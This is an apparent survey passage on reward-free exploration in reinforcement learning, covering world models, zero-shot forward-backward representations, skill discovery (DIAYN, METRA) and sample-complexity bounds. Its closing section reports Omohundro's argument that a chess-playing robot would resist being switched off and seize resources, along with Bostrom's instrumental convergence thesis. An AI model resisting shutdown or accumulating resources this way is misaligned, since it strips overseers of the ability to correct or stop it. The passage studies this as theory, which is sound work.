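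They also added a planner called Dyna-MPC. Before each action, the agent imagines many short sequences of actions in its world model, some from its policy and some drawn at random. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward plus the critic's estimate of the reward after the sequence ends. It then draws new random sequences close to the best ones and scores those too. After several rounds, it performs the first action of the resulting plan.

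| Agent, learning from images | Average score over 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| No exploration, no world model | 17.7% |
| No exploration, world model | 28.2% |
| Disagreement, no world model | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore | 76.6% |
| Plan2Explore, keeping only the useful parts | 83.1% |
| The same, with the planner | 88.9% |
| The same, with a different exploration reward | 93.6% |

How the agent used its experience mattered more than which exploration reward it followed to collect it. Plan2Explore, which combines a world model with nearly the same disagreement reward, beat disagreement alone by almost 38 points. Switching to the reward in the last row, which measures how much each new observation changes the agent's beliefs about the state of the world, added less than five.

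The percentages in the table don't all use the same reference score. Judging by the raw scores, the 39.0% compares disagreement with the reference agent of Laskin and colleagues, while the 93.6% compares the final method with Dreamer after 2 million rewarded steps. Measured against Dreamer, disagreement would score about 38%, so the different references don't explain the gap. The final method did worse than its average on the hardest tasks, scoring 596 at running on two legs and 642 at running on four, about three quarters of the reference scores in the earlier table.

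A result near 94% leaves little room for progress on this benchmark, and Rajeswar and colleagues asked for harder ones. The comparison by Keller and colleagues also suggests that harder benchmarks are needed, since their exploring agents did much better in simulated control than in Craftax. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also began testing agents with larger bodies and testing agents without fine-tuning.

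### What the data are worth without the explorer

Fine-tuning tests can undervalue a good explorer. By the end of its month alone, the household robot's policy may only seek out the few parts of the flat it hasn't yet explored, which is a bad starting point for learning to carry mugs. A tester who keeps only the policy would find the robot useless, even though its log may contain hundreds of moments with a mug in its gripper.

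The "collect, relabel, learn" procedure of Yarats and colleagues avoids this by keeping only the data each method collected. Every method then gets the same learning algorithm and the same number of updates, so differences in the final scores come from the data. A method that does well here but badly after fine-tuning has explored well but learned behavior that doesn't suit the new task.

On the walker, policies trained on data from APS, a competence-based explorer, did about as well as policies trained on data from the best-known knowledge-based and data-based explorers. All three did much better than policies trained on data from random movements. A single log was enough to nearly solve both standing and walking, but performance on running still fell some way short. At least for this body, the weakness of competence-based exploration seems to lie in the networks and not in the data the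 agent collected.

To test whether the data needed to be exploratory, Yarats and colleagues also trained an agent to stand and saved all its data. They then trained policies for standing, walking, running and flipping on either this data or data from ProtoRL. The policies trained on ProtoRL's data scored 106% higher on average. The standing data worked well for standing and poorly for the other tasks, much like the world model that Sekar and colleagues trained on a single task. An owner who expects only one kind of request might still prefer to train the robot on it directly.

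An algorithm that learns from a fixed log can't try things out, so it may overestimate an action that never appears in the log and have no way to correct the mistake. Designers therefore usually add rules that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. On exploratory data, however, TD3, an ordinary algorithm with no such rules, usually beat three methods that had them. Yarats and colleagues suggest that varied data leave the algorithm less to guess about and let it combine parts of different episodes. If the household robot once moved a mug from the shelf to the table and on another day moved one from the table to the sink, TD3 can learn to take a mug from the shelf to the sink. A rule that made it imitate whole episodes would make this harder.

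### Acting on a new reward without any training

Relabelling still requires a round of training for each new reward. *Forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), let an agent do that training before the reward arrives.

The method depends on separating where a policy goes from what anyone pays for being there. Suppose an agent in state s takes action a and then follows a policy π. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected number of future visits to state s′, with later visits discounted by γ. The total future reward is then

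Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. M doesn't depend on the reward, so the agent can learn it while exploring. But M depends on the policy, and there are too many policies to store one M for each. Touati and Ollivier give each policy a label z, which is a short list of numbers, and train two networks, F and B, so that

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the agent's data, and F · B means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. F describes the future that follows from an action, and B describes a state as a destination. Putting this into the formula for Q gives

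Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′) · B(s′) over the data.

The policy with label z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. When a reward arrives, the agent computes z_r and follows the policy with that label, which is the best policy for that reward as far as the approximation holds. The agent learns F and B without any reward, using the rule that the future visits from a state are the next state plus γ times the future visits from that next state.

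Suppose the household robot has a mug and can commit to taking it to the shelf, one step away, or to the sink, four steps away. The mug stays wherever the robot takes it. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits to the shelf is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The mug would reach the sink three steps later than the shelf, so the discounted number of visits to the sink is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. If each list has one number for the sink and one for the shelf, F is (7.29, 0) for the trip to the sink and (0, 10) for the trip to the shelf.

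In the robot's log, the mug is in the sink 10% of the time, on the shelf 40% of the time and somewhere else for the rest. B has to cancel these frequencies, so B is (10, 0) for the sink, (0, 2.5) for the shelf and (0, 0) elsewhere. Two owners now make requests:

- The first pays 1 for a mug in the sink and nothing else. The average is z_r = 0.1 × 1 × (10, 0) = (1, 0). The sink trip scores 7.29 and the shelf trip 0, so the robot goes to the sink.
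- The second pays 1 for the sink and 0.8 for the shelf, which gives z_r = (1, 0.8). The sink trip still scores 7.29, but the shelf trip scores 8, so the robot goes to the shelf because it is so much closer.

The robot did no training in either case. It never needed a picture of the result, and it could weigh one outcome against another, which LEXA's goal images don't allow. But it can only respond to what B records. In this example, B is (0, 0) throughout the journey, so adding a penalty for noise along the way would leave z_r unchanged, and the robot would be as loud as before. Longer lists capture more, but a network of fixed size always leaves something out.

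In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati and colleagues tested the method on tasks from the benchmark of Laskin and colleagues, using existing logs of exploration. With a good log, the zero-shot agent reached 85% of the score of agents trained with the reward. They also tested related methods that fix the description of states beforehand, for example by compressing them or by predicting transitions. Most of those did well in some cases and badly in others. Because the logs already existed, the results don't show whether the agent would have gathered good exploration data itself.

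That second problem is much harder with a humanoid body, because most of the ways it can move make it fall over. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Meta Motivo to control a simulated humanoid, using forward-backward representations and recordings of human movement that had no rewards or action labels. A discriminator compared the humanoid's behaviour with the recordings, and its output was used to push the policies to cover similar states. The trained network could then pursue a new reward, reach a target pose or copy a movement without further training. It did better than other methods that train without a task reward and was competitive with agents trained for the individual tasks.

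This is probably the most impressive zero-shot result of its kind, but it is weaker evidence for exploration on its own than the 85% result, because the recordings guided the humanoid toward the small part of its possible movements that people care about. The language model in OMNI did much the same with tasks.

### METRA and the argument over why it works

If the trouble with DIAYN is that lying down in different poses counts as having different skills, a better reward would ask how far apart the skills lead. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) built such a method in *METRA*. The agent receives a random direction z for each episode and earns

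r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

at every step, where φ is a learned map that turns each state into a short list of numbers. The agent must learn φ so that no single step moves it more than one unit on the map. The rewards of an episode then add up to the distance travelled on the map in direction z.

Suppose a walker can get from standing to a particular pose on the floor in 5 steps. φ can place that pose at most 5 units from standing, so a skill that ends there can earn at most 5. A skill that carries the walker steadily in one direction for 200 steps could earn up to 200. DIAYN's maximum reward per step is the same for both skills. LEXA's temporal distance similarly treats places as far apart when they take long to reach.

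Park and colleagues report that METRA was the first method to discover varied ways for a quadruped and a humanoid to move around from images alone, without external reward. The agent can also use the map to reach a goal directly, by setting z to point from its current position on the map to the goal's. For other rewards, a new controller has to learn which skill to use when. METRA seems best suited to tasks that involve getting somewhere, because its own training reward gives the agent little reason to learn to balance or to hold something still.

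Park and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from replacing *mutual information*, which DIAYN maximises and which measures how well states and skills predict each other, with a measure that takes account of distance. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2025) argue instead that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success. To support this, they built a simpler method, *contrastive successor features*, which they report performs as well as METRA.

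The new method keeps the same reward and drops the limit of one unit per step. It trains φ to make the expression

Δ · z − ξ · log Σ exp(Δ · zⱼ)

as large as possible, where Δ is the change φ(s′) − φ(s), the zⱼ are random skills that the agent was not following, and ξ is a constant. The expression is large when a step fits the agent's actual skill and fits the others badly. This is still a test of whether one can recognise the skill, as in DIAYN, but it looks at how the state changed and not at the state itself. For an owner, the dispute makes little difference, because both sides agree that the behaviour is good. It matters to anyone trying to improve on METRA, since it suggests that the measure of distance may be less important than the form of the reward.

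DIAYN itself did better in a recent experiment with a simulated fruit fly, though the test had no reward. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained the fly with 20 intrinsic rewards, froze each policy and placed the fly on a floating ball in the dark. They compared the simulated flies' turns, and their network activity before a turn, with recordings of nine real flies. DIAYN was the closest match. Their version of contrastive successor features produced much less variety in turning from one run to the next.

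The set-up favoured DIAYN, given Laskin and colleagues' explanation for its failures. The fly chose among seven ready-made movements, such as walking forward and turning left, and its training episodes ended early if its body stayed too low, so it could hardly have learned a set of skills that were mostly ways of lying down. The result may be evidence about how animals explore, but a method that closely matches a fly's behaviour can still prepare an agent poorly for a reward set by someone else.

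### What predicts success

In nearly all of these tests, the agent keeps the same body and stays in the same world when the new reward arrives. Rajeswar and colleagues call this a main limitation of the benchmark, because it favors agents that have learned how that world works. In another test, their agent explored with an undisturbed walker or quadruped, then learned to walk with delays, random noise and alterations to its body and sensors, at three levels of severity.

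Exploring first still gave the agent an advantage over one that started from scratch with the same 100,000 rewarded steps. At the easy and medium levels, the quadruped even did better than a Dreamer agent trained on the disturbed body for 1 million steps. At those levels it also clearly beat an agent that had prepared with random movements, but Rajeswar and colleagues don't claim such a lead at the hardest level. The task was always walking on the same kind of body, so the household equivalent is a robot with a worn gripper, and a robot moved to a different flat would face a larger change.

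The data the agent collects also matters, and wider coverage isn't always better. On the arm, policies trained on a log of random movements did better than those trained on logs from any of the eight exploration methods. Yarats and colleagues explain that the exploration methods pushed the arm to positions outside its workspace that earned little reward, while random movements kept the hand close to where it started. On a simulated cheetah, even the policy trained on the best exploration log ran much worse than a good runner. They think the exploration logs contained too little of the fast running that earns reward.

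Rajeswar and colleagues have a more direct, though weak, measure of this. They calculated how much intrinsic reward near-perfect performances of each of the 12 tasks would earn. When the reward is based on surprise or novelty, a low value suggests that the explorer already knows that part of the world. Agents tended to score better on the tasks with low values. The correlation was −0.60 for the best explorer (p = 0.04), −0.54 for prediction error, −0.34 for Plan2Explore and −0.03 for random network distillation. Only the first is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and if the four tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 19% of the time.

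The agent also has to find out what the reward is. Rajeswar and colleagues gave their agent this information in advance, so it could learn to predict the reward while it explored. This made little difference for the walker and the quadruped, which receive some reward at almost every step. It helped the arm, which otherwise spends some of its 100,000 steps searching for the place where it gets a reward.

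A zero-shot agent that infers the reward from examples has a similar difficulty. Suppose the mug is in the sink in one of every thousand moments of the household robot's log, and the owner labels 1,000 moments chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows the mug in the sink, in which case every label is 0, z_r is (0, 0), and the robot cannot rank one trip above another. Labelling 5,000 moments would cut that risk to under 1%. If the owner can find a single recording of the mug in the sink, the robot can use B for that moment as z_r without averaging, but this works only if the robot has put a mug there before.

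## Can exploration without reward prepare an agent for every reward?

The experiments so far tested a few rewards on each body, so they don't show whether an owner's next request would require something the robot never practised. Theorists have asked how long an agent must explore to be ready for any reward, and how it should spend that time.

### Exploring once for any reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study a strict form of the problem, in which the agent can't act again once it has finished exploring. Somebody names a reward function, possibly the most awkward one they can think of, and the agent has to plan a good policy from its records. This resembles the "collect, relabel, learn" procedure of Yarats and colleagues, but it comes with a guarantee, which depends on five quantities:

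- S, the number of states
- A, the number of actions
- H, the number of steps in an episode
- ε, how far the agent's total reward may fall short of the best possible, if each step pays between 0 and 1
- p, the probability that the guarantee fails

Jin and colleagues prove that there is an algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − p, finds a policy within ε of the best for every possible reward function after at most

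c · (H⁵S²Aι/ε² + H⁷S⁴Aι³/ε)

episodes, where c is a constant and ι = log(SAH/(pε)). For small ε, the first term is the larger one. The number of rewards doesn't appear in the formula. The owners could make ten requests or ten million, choosing each one after seeing how the robot handled the last, and the robot would not need to explore again.

They also prove that, in some environments, any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, whereas an agent with a single reward known in advance needs about SAH²/ε². Preparing for every reward therefore takes about S times as many episodes. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.2, and leaving out constants and logarithms, one reward takes about 1 million episodes and every reward takes about 100 million. Training the robot afresh for each of 100 requests would, very roughly, take as many episodes as preparing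 it for every reward.

The power of H differs between the upper and lower bounds of Jin and colleagues. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) closes this gap for environments where the effect of an action can depend on the step at which the agent takes it. It proves a lower bound of order S²AH³/ε², which earlier algorithms already match up to logarithmic factors.

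### Why every reward costs more than one

The extra factor of S arises because the agent has to know more about each action. Suppose the household robot rolls a ball 10,000 times, and each time the ball is equally likely to stop on any of 100 floor tiles. If the owners had decided beforehand to reward 50 particular tiles, the robot would need to estimate only the total probability of those 50. The standard error would be √(0.25/10,000), or 0.005, however many tiles there were.

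To be ready for every reward, the robot needs all 100 probabilities. Its estimate for each tile is off by about 0.001, too high for some tiles and too low for others. If a reward is given only for the tiles the robot has overestimated, the errors add up to about 0.04, eight times the error for a single reward fixed in advance. Cutting the error to 0.005 would take 64 times as many rolls. The ratio between the two errors grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, so the data the robot needs grow in proportion to the number of outcomes.

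An ordinary owner doesn't choose requests by looking for the robot's mistakes, and the agent needs less exploration if it has to serve only a limited list of rewards, fixed before it explores. This easier problem is called *reward-agnostic exploration*. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm that needs exploration in proportion to log N, where N is the number of rewards on the list, so a list of a million rewards requires only twice as much exploration as a list of a thousand. The lower-bound proof of Jin and colleagues uses a number of rewards that grows exponentially with S. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to S, which also explains the extra factor.

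The saving is harder to realise than this suggests. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm for the easier problem needs about

SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε

episodes, again leaving out logarithms. Its second term is the larger one unless ε is below 1/(SH), which is 0.001 in our example. At ε = 0.2, the first term is 10 million and the second is 2 billion. That is still a large improvement on an earlier algorithm, whose second term was S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε, and Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that a gap remains when the agent needs only moderate accuracy.

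### Visiting every state that matters

Uneven exploration leaves some rewards badly served. Suppose the robot has tried the door in three rooms 900, 90 and 10 times, and each door really opens on half of the attempts. The standard error of the measured rate is √(0.25/n):

| Room | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 0.017 |
| Second | 90 | 0.053 |
| Third | 10 | 0.158 |

In the third room, the door's measured rate will be 30% or lower, or 70% or higher, about a third of the time. Suppose the robot can also leave through a hatch that opens 40% of the time, and has tried it 10 times. If the owners then reward the robot for leaving the room, it will rate the hatch above the door about one time in four. With 900 attempts at each, it would almost never make that mistake.

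An agent can't visit every state equally often, because some states are hard to reach whatever it does. Jin and colleagues call a state *significant* at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ, and they ignore the rest. They set δ = ε/(2SH²). There are SH combinations of state and step. The agent reaches each ignored one with probability less than δ and loses at most H in reward by acting badly there, so ignoring them loses at most SH · δ · H = ε/2 in total. In the example with 100 states, δ is one in 100,000.

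Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state and each step, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It trains on this reward with EULER, an existing algorithm, and keeps the resulting policies.
2. It collects data by running policies drawn at random from the whole collection, with a random action at the state each one aims for.
3. It estimates every transition probability by counting.
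4. When the reward arrives, it plans in the estimated environment.

In the first step, the agent takes each state as a goal, much like an autotelic agent that practices all its goals equally, whatever its progress. Jin and colleagues chose EULER because its error shrinks when the best achievable score is low, as it is for a state that even the best policy seldom reaches.

The first two steps guarantee that, for every significant state s, every action a and every policy π,

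P_π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ 2SAH

where P_π is the probability that the policy π takes action a in state s at a given step, and μ is the probability of the same event in the exploration data. In the example, 2SAH is 8,000. If some policy could have the robot pulling the cupboard handle at step 5 in 80% of episodes, the data contain that moment in at least one episode in 10,000. That is rare, but 100 million episodes would include it about 10,000 times.

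With this coverage, the estimated environment predicts the score of any policy under any reward to within ε. The agent can then lose up to ε by underrating the best policy, another ε if its planner falls short of the best plan, and another ε by overrating the policy it picks. The total loss is at most 3ε, and a constant factor more data reduces it to ε.

### Spreading visits evenly

Training separate policies for every state and step is out of the question for a robot with cameras. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, propose a single objective that an agent can pursue as a substitute. The agent looks for the policy with the highest state entropy,

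H(d) = −Σ d(s) · log d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps discounted. Entropy is highest when the agent spends its time evenly. For the three rooms, visited 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, it is 0.36, compared with a maximum of log 3, or 1.10.

The algorithm builds up a mixture of policies. In each round it estimates d(s), how often the current mixture visits each state s, and trains a new policy with a reward of roughly −log d(s) for being in state s. It then adds the new policy to the mixture with a small weight. In the three rooms, the rewards would be about 0.11, 2.41 and 4.61, so the new policy goes to the third. If it stays there and gets a weight of 0.1, the rooms' shares of visits become 81%, 8.1% and 10.9%. Skew-Fit has the same aim, and chooses rare states as goals more often.

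Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture gets within ε of the highest possible entropy, provided that the agent can train well on each reward and accurately estimate how often it visits each state. The number of rounds that guarantees this grows in proportion to the number of states. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, that number is about 25 million, and each round requires training a new policy. This is a worst-case figure. They also ran the method on several standard control tasks as a proof of concept.

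An agent can come close to maximum entropy while learning nothing about some states. Suppose a robot visits 999 of 1,000 rooms equally often and never enters the last. Its entropy is log 999, only about 0.001 below the maximum of log 1,000. Jin and colleagues found that an exact entropy maximiser would cover the states about as well as their own method, but that an approximate one needs an error of order 1/S, where S is the number of states, which makes the number of episodes grow with S⁵.

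Ridel and Cohen use a stricter objective, maximising the sum of log μ over all states, actions and steps. The sum is minus infinity if the agent never tries a reachable combination, so the best solution must include all of them. They approximate this objective by giving the agent a reward of 1/(c + n) for a combination it has tried n times. With c = 10, for illustration, the rewards for the three doors would be 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. Their analysis uses a much larger c, which keeps the rewards stable and accounts for combinations that the agent can hardly ever reach.

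Discounting can also lead an agent to neglect distant places. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state reached after 50 steps counts about 0.5% as much as one at the start, so a policy can have high discounted entropy without exploring far. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) argues that the agent should often care about where it spends its time in the long run, and maximises an average reward per step instead. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) extends the objective to several agents that explore parallel copies of an environment. It proves how quickly the entropy of their recorded visits approaches its long-run value, then trains policies on the data the agents collect.

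In a large state space, even a perfect maximiser may be of little use. If a kitchen has 20 objects that can each be in 10 places, there are 10²⁰ possible arrangements, but a month has only about 2.6 million seconds. The robot would see the mug in the sink fairly often, but almost certainly never the one arrangement its owners call tidy. With camera images, the agent can't count visits unless it groups similar frames, as Go-Explore does. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that counting states was the most efficient method in small grid worlds but struggled with pixels. It recommends maximum entropy as an alternative when there are many states and few actions, but warns that it may work poorly when many actions are useless.

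An agent can also visit states evenly without learning much about its environment. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a three-state environment in which one action at the start would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximises state entropy instead goes to an uninformative state and stays there. This constructed example shows that the objective can fail, but not how often it does.

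### Skills that are easy to tell apart

An agent can also prepare by learning a set of distinct behaviours. DIAYN, whose disappointing benchmark results came up in the last section, takes its name from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*. With Z for the skill code, and with S and A now standing for the agent's state and action, the objective is

I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S)

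I is mutual information and H is entropy. The first term is large when the states the agent visits reveal which skill it is following. The second rewards varied actions. The third penalises skills that an observer could tell apart only by their actions, since pressing harder on a cup that doesn't move makes no difference to the kitchen. The expression simplifies to

H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z]

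H[Z] is constant, because the agent draws the codes with equal probability. The agent can therefore improve the objective in two ways, by making the skill easier to guess from the state and by making each skill act more randomly. The randomness pushes skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly near states another skill visits will stray into them and become harder to recognise. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in simple grid worlds the best solution divides the states evenly among the skills, with each skill spread evenly over its share. With 100 tiles and four skills, each skill would cover 25 tiles, so together they would cover the floor evenly.

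Eysenbach and colleagues fixed the probabilities of the codes because an earlier method, which learned them, soon practised only a handful of skills. DIAYN learned to make a simulated cheetah run forwards and backwards and do flips, though some skills consisted of falling over. A four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk in many curves, but never in a straight line. When the researchers picked the best skill for each standard task and trained it further on the reward, it learned faster than a policy trained from scratch for all three bodies. The comparison leaves out the time spent exploring, which is reasonable if practice is easy to get and rewards are hard to obtain, or if many tasks share the same preparation.

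### What a set of skills can and can't cover

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked how skills of this kind can help with a reward that has not been chosen yet. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends in each state. With three rooms, the shares are three numbers that add up to 1, so every policy is a point on a triangle. The achievable policies form a region with flat sides and corners. If the owners assign rewards of 0, 1 and 5 to time in the three rooms, a policy with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Because the score is a weighted sum of the shares, some corner always has the highest score, and every corner is the best policy for some reward.

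An agent that only picks from its skills would therefore need one for every corner. Maximising the mutual information between states and skills does put each skill at a corner, so none is useless. But it keeps only the corners furthest from the average of all the skills, so the skills must all be equally far from that average. Each skill adds one equation, that its distance from the average equals this common distance. The unknowns are the S − 1 free numbers in the average and the common distance, where S is the number of states, so outside special cases there can be at most S different skills.

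With S states and A actions, there can be up to A^S corners. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is up to 1,048,576 corners but at most 10 skills. Giving the agent more codes doesn't help, because the extra ones duplicate existing skills. In one three-state example, there are only two skills, because a third would lower the mutual information.

The average of the skills has a better guarantee. Suppose the agent starts from a distribution ρ over states, and then somebody names a reward r. Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost of adapting as

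cost(ρ, r) = min over ρ* of [ best possible reward − reward of ρ* + D(ρ* ‖ ρ) ]

where ρ* is where the agent ends up and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far that is from where it started. They prove that the starting point with the smallest worst-case cost is the average state distribution of the skills, and that this cost equals the maximum mutual information. The agent can produce that average by picking one of its skills at random and following it.

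Suppose the robot can stay in any of the three rooms indefinitely. The best skills are to stay in the first, the second or the third, and averaging them gives one third of the time in each room. If the owners offer a huge reward for one room, the robot has to move there completely, and the distance is log 3, or 1.10, whichever room they choose. For a robot that starts with 90%, 9% and 1% of its time in the three rooms, the distance is only 0.11 to the first room but 4.61 to the third. The even start is best if the owners choose the room farthest from the robot's start. If they nearly always want something from the first room, the uneven start is better.

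The theorem's model of adaptation is quite far from how agents learn, because it has the agent move directly from one distribution over states to another and ignores the work of finding which policy changes would achieve that. Eysenbach and colleagues call this idealised and somewhat unrealistic. Their analysis also gives every skill its own parameters, whereas DIAYN trains one network for all skills, and that network may not be able to represent every policy. The theorem is therefore compatible with DIAYN's poor fine-tuning scores, since a network can produce a good distribution over states and still learn slowly.

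### Assumptions that fail in a home

The bounds of Jin and colleagues are useful only if the number of states is small enough to count. Later work replaces the table of states with descriptions that let the agent generalise. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) does this for *linear* environments, in which transitions and rewards are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) claims that in such environments the penalty for not knowing the reward disappears. This need not conflict with the factor of S, because the two results compare worst cases over different families of environments. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further by using a *kernel*, a measure of similarity that lets the agent apply what it sees in one state to similar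 ones. Somebody still has to choose the features or the kernel, much as engineers chose the goal spaces of the early robots.

The theory also assumes that the agent returns to the start after each episode. A simulated robot that breaks a mug can be reset, but a real one may get only one chance to find something out. Viteri and colleagues give an example with two unknown facts, each equally likely to be true or false. The agent's first action reveals one of them, and it can never learn the other. If it checks the first fact with probability s, its error in reproducing what it would have seen by checking a given fact is (1 − s)/2 for the first and s/2 for the second. At s = 0.7, the errors are 0.15 and 0.35. No policy brings both to zero, so none can prepare the agent for every reward.

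In another of their examples, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or never. On its first step, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display of random digits and colours. An agent that skips the inspection can never make up for it by waiting, because however long the alarm stays silent, it could still ring later. Yet an agent that maximises a reward for surprising observations, or for control over what it sees, chooses the display. So does an agent that maximises a standard novelty bonus, if it is scored over at least 64 steps. An agent that maximises a reward for information gained, with any discount on later steps, inspects the machine.

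Viteri and colleagues analyse the policies that these rewards favour but leave out the experience an agent gathers while learning them. An agent that trains over many episodes would probably have tried both options, so the problem mainly concerns agents that can't start again. They also construct a score that rises with every genuine improvement in exploration, but prove that no algorithm can compute such a score in general. In a small planning study, a simplified version did better than a standard reward for information in 18 of 22 sets of environments, though they don't claim that it would do so more widely.

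Finally, the agent can prepare for any reward only in the environment it explored. The dynamics may vary from step to step within an episode, as in Ridel and Cohen's analysis, but they must vary in the same way in every episode. If somebody oils the hinges in the first room and the door now opens 95% of the time, the robot's 900 earlier attempts still give a rate of about 50%, with a standard error of only 0.017, and it will plan using that outdated rate.

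## Do these agents have a drive for information that does not depend on their goal?

If somebody oils the hinges, the household robot can discover that its estimate is out of date only by trying the door again. It might do that for any of three reasons:

- **Built-in curiosity.** Its designers gave it a reward for gathering information, and trying the door earns some.
- **Instrumental information-seeking.** It has to leave the room, and a better estimate helps it choose between the door and the hatch.
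- **A learned information drive.** It practised in places where checking doors paid off, and it keeps checking after the reward has stopped and the answer makes no difference.

Built-in curiosity, instrumental information-seeking and a learned drive for information look the same to someone who sees a robot rattle a door once. Built-in curiosity ends when the designers remove the reward, and instrumental information-seeking ends when the information stops being useful. A learned drive would persist in every new task, and it is the only one of the three that would be a product of training.

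*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition of an intrinsically motivating activity as one whose interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever that information means. An agent with such a reward will seek information regardless of any outside goal, because its designers wrote the reward that way. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standard it uses is its own. A robot with a novelty bonus evaluates itself, but by a standard its designers chose. Its curious behaviour while the bonus is on therefore shows that the bonus works, but not whether training has produced a drive.

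### What a look is worth

Decision theory has a formula for whether information is worth its price:

net value of a look = E[ max over a of E(U | a, o) ] − max over a of E(U | a) − c

Here a is an action, o is what the agent sees when it looks, U is the value of the outcome, and c is the penalty for looking. The first term is the value the agent expects if it looks before choosing, and the second is the value it expects if it chooses now.

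Suppose a prize of 1 lies behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and each look subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. An agent that guesses gets 0.5 on average. An agent that looks behind one door knows where the prize is and gets 1 before the deduction, a gain of 0.5. Looking at the wallpaper also subtracts 0.1 but doesn't help the agent choose. The last column adds a curiosity bonus of 0.2 for every look.

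| Look | Gain in expected prize | Cost | Net value | Net value with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a door | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| At the wallpaper | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

An agent without the bonus looks only behind the door, while an agent with it also looks at the wallpaper. A tester can tell them apart only by whether they look at the wallpaper, and only if the penalty for looking is set at the right level. With a penalty of 0.3 per look, both agents would still look behind the door and neither would look at the wallpaper, so a tester would see no difference.

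The tester also has to know what the agent believes. If the agent is 95% sure that the prize is on the left, looking raises its expected reward by 0.05 but carries a penalty of 0.1, so it should open the left door without looking. An agent that looks anyway may be curious, or it may be less sure than the tester thinks.

Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that in this kind of model, information never has negative value, leaving aside the resources spent to get it, and has no value if it will never affect a decision. He adds that the model relies on assumptions that are often false, including that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't see what it knows.

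### Would almost any goal make an agent seek information?

If information helps with nearly every goal, an agent might seek it whatever its designers wanted. The general argument goes back to Omohundro (2008), who called tendencies of this kind "drives". In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that a robot that only plays chess will resist being switched off, because it could then play no more games. It will also try to improve itself and acquire resources, because both lead to more or better chess.

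The resources Omohundro lists in the talk are space, time, free energy and matter, but not information. The closest he comes to a drive for information is a drive for self-knowledge. He expects nearly every system that changes its own code to model itself carefully first, because a change could alter its goals by mistake.

Bostrom makes the argument for information more directly. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He includes better reasoning among these goals because it improves decisions, and for similar reasons he expects agents to value "many kinds of information".

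He doesn't expect agents to value every kind of knowledge. An agent with a reliable expert to ask may have little use for its own knowledge. Learning takes time and effort, and an agent may have a goal that requires it to stay ignorant of something. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

The argument implies that information-seeking is common, but not that it is independent of the goal. Suppose the household robot gets 100 different requests, and knowing what is in the cupboard helps with 90 of them. A purely instrumental robot opens the cupboard for those 90, while a robot with an information drive may open it for all 100. Only the other ten requests distinguish the two robots, and an argument about most goals doesn't cover those ten. Relatedly, Bostrom objects to the word "drive"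 because it suggests a psychological urge. Filing a tax return serves many people's goals, but nobody would normally say that people have a drive to file one.

An agent that seeks information only to serve its goal can still be very persistent about it. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep checking that it really has 32, and it would never have a reason to stop if checking had no downside and there was nothing better to do.

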